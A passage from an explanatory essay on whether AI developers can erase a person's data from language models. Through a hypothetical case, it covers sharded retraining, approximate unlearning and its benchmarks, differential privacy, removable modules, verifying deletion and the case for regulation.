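1. The developer divides the training data at random into equal parts, called shards.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models share nothing with each other.
3. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
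4. When someone asks for deletion, it retrains only the models whose shards contained that person's data.

With 20 shards, one request about one record costs 5% of a full training run. Several requests cost less than 5% each, because some fall in the same shard, but the total rises quickly. The chance that a given shard escapes one random request is 19/20. With S shards and K requests in a batch, the expected share of shards that need retraining is:

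1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

| Requests in the batch | Shards affected, out of 20 | Share of full training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Handling sixty requests therefore takes nearly as much computation as retraining the whole model. The same formula applies to a single person whose data are scattered. If 20 documents mention Verbeek and the developer distributed them at random, her request alone affects about 12.8 shards. The developer could put everything about her in one shard, but it would have to find all of those documents before training, and many of them mention other people too.

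In the last refinement, called slicing, the developer feeds each shard to its model in stages and saves the weights before each one. To delete a record, the developer restarts training from the weights saved just before the stage that added it. On average this cuts the retraining for one request by at most a third, but it requires storing many copies of the weights.

Sharding also makes the system less accurate, because each model learns from less data. When Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards on two simple tasks, recognizing house numbers and classifying shoppers, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and retraining was 2.5 to 4.6 times as fast. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, retraining for 39 requests was only 1.36 times as fast. Accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, counting an answer as right if the correct category was among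 the system's top five guesses.

On another image task, starting each shard's model from one already trained on public images recovered most of the lost accuracy. With ten shards, the system's first guess was right only about four percentage points less often. But SISA cannot remove anything the starting model learned. For a chatbot, the starting model would be the one trained on the web, where most of the personal data are.

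*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's guarantee also requires that people's deletion requests not depend on what the model has produced. Chatbot complaints seem likely to break this condition. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, for example, complained because of what ChatGPT produced about him. If people request deletion because of the model's answers, the set of remaining records carries some information about the deleted ones. The paper shows how to restore a guarantee by assigning records to each shard independently, so that a record can be in several shards or in none.

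Bogen and colleagues note that a developer has to train a model in shards from the beginning, so the method cannot be applied to existing models such as Meta's Llama 3. The developer of a new chatbot could use it, but dividing the text into 20 shards would mean running 20 models for every answer, each trained on a twentieth of the text.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines the task by dividing the training data into a forget set, such as Verbeek's documents, and a retain set, which is everything else. The goal is a model that behaves as if the developer had trained it only on the retain set.

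The developer cannot aim at that target directly, because it does not have the retrained model to copy. A common substitute is to train the model a little more so as to minimize:

error on the retain set − λ × error on the forget set

The second term makes the model worse at predicting Verbeek's documents, and λ sets how strongly. But a model retrained without her documents would not be especially bad at predicting her concert programme, since it would have been trained on thousands of others. If the developer sets λ too high, the model becomes unusually bad at predicting her text in particular, which could reveal that she asked for deletion.

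To test such methods, researchers need a case where they know what the retrained model would do. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, created one by inventing 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors do not exist, no model has read about them. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget some of them. *ICCU* (2026) describes the standard versions of the test, which remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Researchers then compare the result with a model that never learned about those authors. Making that model takes little compute because it needs only fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried was effective.

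MUSE, another widely used test, instead uses real text from the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) explains that a method has to remove both the wording and the facts. The test covers about 11 million tokens, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025).

Both tests are probably easier than Verbeek's request, because the developer knows exactly which text to remove, and in TOFU the model learned that text last, in a neat format. The survey also lists a test on 200 real celebrities whom models learned about in pre-training. That test is closer to an erasure request, although the people most likely to want erasure are not celebrities.

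Methods that appear to work can also fail later. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used a standard method to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. Fewer than ten steps of further training reversed the effect. They cite other research in which routine compression of the model brought information back, though nobody was trying to recover it. A developer could therefore delete Verbeek's data, compress the model to save money and unknowingly restore the data.

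A fact can also survive unlearning because other facts imply it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that models could often work out an unlearned fact from related ones. For example, a model that no longer states who Verbeek's mother is may still state who her brother is, and who his mother is. Wang and colleagues made models forget more thoroughly by also removing selected supporting facts. Here, that would mean deleting a fact about the brother, who has not requested it.

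Ordinary unlearning already erases by accident a good deal of what a model also learned from other documents. When Ghosal and colleagues used two standard methods to make a model unlearn single Wikipedia articles, the model lost facts it had also learned from similar articles at roughly the same rate as facts found only in the target article.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, argue that people use "unlearning" to mean two different things. Removal means the data did not influence the weights, while suppression means the product is less likely to output certain content. Most methods that researchers call unlearning for language models are suppression. The group says these methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and are more like alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developer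 wants.

Suppression and removal can't substitute for each other, because suppression leaves the data in the weights and removal does not stop the model from producing the same content another way. The paper's clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers used only openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had put their holiday photographs from Disney World under open licenses. Similarly, a model retrained without Verbeek's telephone number could still produce it by chance, since it has learned what Belgian telephone numbers look like.

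Whether a person needs removal or suppression depends on the complaint. If Verbeek objects that the developer used her data without a legal basis, only removal addresses that. If she fears what strangers can find out, she needs suppression, and retraining alone may not be enough. But a filter has to store the details it blocks, so the developer must keep Verbeek on a list to stop a chatbot from mentioning her.

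In the law review article *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad view unlearning more favorably, as one remedy among several. They suggest that developers use resource-intensive exact methods for legally significant requests and filters for everyday protection, with regulators matching the remedy to the harm. They also warn that a model may retain traces of a person even if it is statistically indistinguishable from one never trained on their data. But full retraining would leave those traces too, because they come from other people's data, and a right to erase one's own data can hardly extend to everything from which someone might infer something about that person.

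### Designing a model for deletion

Removal is more likely to work if the developer plans for it before training. The simplest plan is to filter the person's data out of the training text, but that cannot help someone who asks after training has begun. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) treats filtering as the gold standard for keeping a capability out of a model, but notes that each different exclusion needs its own training run.

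Differential privacy takes another approach and limits how much any record can affect the model. During training, the developer caps the size of the adjustment that each piece of text can cause, then adds random noise to the total. Consider any outcome, such as the finished model completing a certain sentence with Verbeek's address. The guarantee is that:

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

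A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, an outcome with a 1% probability when a record is left out of the training data could have a probability of at most about 7.4% when it is included.

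The "record" here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, not a person. If Verbeek appears in two sequences, the general guarantee for her uses an ε of 4, and the 1% could rise to about 55%. If she appears in ten, ε is 20 and e²⁰ is about 485 million, so the formula no longer limits anything. These are worst cases, and the real effect may be far smaller. Google's researchers tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training text and found no memorized passages, whereas all the earlier Gemma models had memorized some.

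Even then, differential privacy does not erase a record, because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, it keeps each record's influence small but above zero. Reducing the influence to zero would require an ε of 0, and then the model could not learn from anyone's data. The method may still help a developer legally, because a model like VaultGemma would have a much better chance than an ordinary one of passing the EDPB's test for anonymity. If it passed, the weights would contain no personal data to erase.

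The loss of quality is large. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. Google's researchers judged VaultGemma roughly comparable to ordinary models from five years earlier. Training it also took 2,048 specialized chips, a lot for such a small model. The noise does less damage when the developer averages over more text at each training step, so each of VaultGemma's 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences.

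Differential privacy may also make the duty of accuracy harder to meet. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims it generated about AI topics. The share of correct claims fell from 37.7% without differential privacy to 31.6% with an ε of 8, a weaker guarantee than VaultGemma's. The private model tended to replace rare facts with false ones rather than leave them out. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A model that protected Verbeek's real birthday in this way might well generate a false one.

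### Removable parts

A developer can instead keep different sources in separate parts of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built from a public core and seven modules, each trained separately on one kind of text, such as news, Reddit posts or computer code. A component called a router selects which modules to use for each token. Removing a module removes all influence of its data, with the same certainty as retraining. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news and hardly changed its performance on other tasks.

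A smaller version of FlexOlmo, with three modules and the core, averaged 47.8 on a set of standard tests. A comparable model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computing power and 51.5 with twice as much, so at equal computing power the separation reduced performance little or not at all. Verbeek's problem is that each module holds a whole collection. If a newspaper and a Reddit user have both written about her, the developer must retrain two modules, and it cannot take out the public core at all.

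In the strongest result so far, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) made each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles separately removable. Their design, called NULLs, divides the neurons (small computing units) in part of each layer into 500 that are active for every article and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article activates its own set of 100 sink neurons, which a random number generator picks using the article's title. Facts that many articles share end up in the 500 common neurons, while a fact from a single article ends up in that article's sink neurons, where fewer other articles interfere with it. To unlearn an article, the developer stops activating its 100 sink neurons.

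Ghosal and colleagues compared this with retraining a model without the articles. Either way, the model lost the facts found only in those articles and kept those that also appeared in others. When they used the same design to remove the Harry Potter books, the model relearned them in further training no faster than a model that had never seen them. On four standard tests, NULLs averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

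This is a considerable advance on earlier methods, but it would not yet satisfy Verbeek. The model had 1 billion weights, and the researchers did not test larger models or the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. The developer must also decide before training what counts as a source. If two articles mention Verbeek's birthday, removing one leaves the fact in place by design, so the developer still has to find every document about her.

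Ghosal and colleagues switched articles off in their tests, which leaves the articles' facts in the weights. They say a developer can delete an article permanently by setting its neurons to zero, but other articles use those neurons too. Each article uses 1/80 of the pool, so the formula for shards applies with S = 80. After 100 permanent deletions, about 72% of the sink neurons would be gone, along with much of what the model had learned from everyone else's articles. A larger pool would reduce this loss. Otherwise the developer would have to rely on the switch and retrain from time to time.

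*Models Designed to Forget* (March 2026) describes a method that stores what a model memorizes about individual examples in a separate memory instead of in shared neurons, so the developer can delete entries. According to the paper, this memory grows with the training data, and the evidence of forgetting comes from tests, without a formal guarantee.

### Models built from other models

Even a perfect deletion changes only the developer's own model, not the models other companies have built from it. Grasshoff and colleagues call these "models in the dark", because companies usually know only their direct suppliers and customers. Verbeek may complain to the company whose chatbot she used without knowing that someone else trained the model, or that a hundred other models are based on it.

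Whether a deletion reaches every copy of a model depends on how the developer distributes it. If the developer offers the model only as an online service, it can update its own servers. If it gives the weights to selected customers, it can send them a new version, and the French authority suggests contracts that require customers to use it. If anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot reach everyone who has them. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like those in ordinary software, but users could turn it off, and the files are many gigabytes in size.

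An update would not fix models already fine-tuned from the old version either. Their weights are different, so a company would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version. Removable parts do not solve this problem, since anyone who has downloaded a model like NULLs could switch Verbeek's article back on.

### Checking that the data have gone

An inspector cannot confirm a deletion by examining the weights. Bourtoule and colleagues note that training on the same data can produce different weights, and that training on different data can produce the same weights. An inspector would therefore need records of the training process, such as the code, the list of documents and the logs of each run. OpenAI gave the Canadian investigators less access than this.

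Questioning a model can show that a deletion failed, but it can't prove that the data is gone, because the next question might bring it out. A model can also reproduce text it never saw. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many they could complete almost word for word. FlexOlmo with its mathematics module completed 0.7%. A model that had never seen the documents completed 0.1%, apparently because some openings allow only one sensible continuation.

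A regulator could address this with its own canaries. It might publish pages about 400 invented people before a developer collects its training data, and later request the deletion of 200 of them. If the developer complied, the model should do no better on questions about those 200 than on questions about invented people who never appeared in any published page. The regulator could test the model on the other 200 to check whether it had learned such facts at all. As with Volkswagen's emissions tests, the developer might learn to recognize the invented people and handle their deletion with special care, so they would have to resemble real people.

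### Which erasure duties developers could meet

The answer depends on what the duty requires and on whether the developer has already trained the model.

| Duty | Models already trained | Models not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee that the model cannot produce a fact about the person | Not possible by removal, because a model can infer or guess the fact | The same |
| Remove every mention of the person | Nobody can reliably find them all | The same, though better records would help |
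| Remove identified documents, with a guarantee | Possible by full retraining, at very high cost | Cheaper with shards or modules, but still costly if requests are frequent |
| Remove identified documents within weeks | Nobody knows how to do it reliably | Researchers have come close on a model with 1 billion weights, without a formal guarantee |
| Remove the data from every derived model | Not possible in practice once the weights are public | Possible only if the developer keeps control of the weights |

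OpenAI says that "untraining" a model is not currently feasible. If it means removing data without retraining, the statement is therefore fair for models it has already built, but it is a much weaker excuse for models it has not started to train. A law could require developers, with a few years' notice, to build new models from which they can remove any document they can identify. This requirement would fit the National Research Council's definition of technology forcing.

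Advance notice would matter more to AI developers than it did to carmakers, because a carmaker could fit a catalytic converter to an existing engine design, while a developer that ignores the problem until training ends has to train the model again. The law would also have to define a document's removal by comparison with a model retrained without it, because no developer could keep a promise that no trace of a person remains.

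### The case against forcing them

The most obvious objection is that these methods make models perform worse. Differential privacy at VaultGemma's level would set developers back by years, and few customers would accept that. The objection is weaker against removable parts, which reduced performance only slightly in FlexOlmo and NULLs. But the NULLs model was small and scored poorly on most tests, as did the ordinary model it was compared with, so the tests might not have revealed a loss that would matter in a leading chatbot.

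Many small developers fine-tune a model that someone else trained, and they have neither the original data nor the money to retrain. A duty to remove data from the whole model would leave them dependent on the original developer or drive them out of the market. The law could require each company to remove only the data it added, and require the original developer to supply updated versions. Even then, large developers could spread the cost of records, storage and audits over far more customers.

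Deletion can also create new privacy risks. Grasshoff and colleagues report studies in which comparing a model before and after unlearning revealed more about the deleted data than either version did alone. In some cases researchers reconstructed the data with high confidence. The risk applies to both exact and approximate unlearning methods. Handling many requests in one update should make it harder to tell whose data was removed, but people have to wait longer. If the old weights are public, anyone can make the comparison at any time.

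Some ways of reducing the cost of deletion would treat people unequally. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting the data of people who are likely to request deletion into small, separate shards, so that retraining after a deletion costs less. They warn that these people may belong to groups that AI systems already treat badly, and that separating their data could make the system less fair to them. Grasshoff and colleagues note that unlearning can also reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

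The hardest objection to answer is that searching for a person's data can itself threaten privacy. To erase everything about Verbeek, a developer needs a tool that can find every document mentioning her, under any spelling, and distinguish her from other women with the same name. A developer that builds this tool for anyone who might ask can assemble a file on almost anybody whose name is on the web. A law could limit the search to documents the person points out, which would protect privacy better but leave more of their data in the model.
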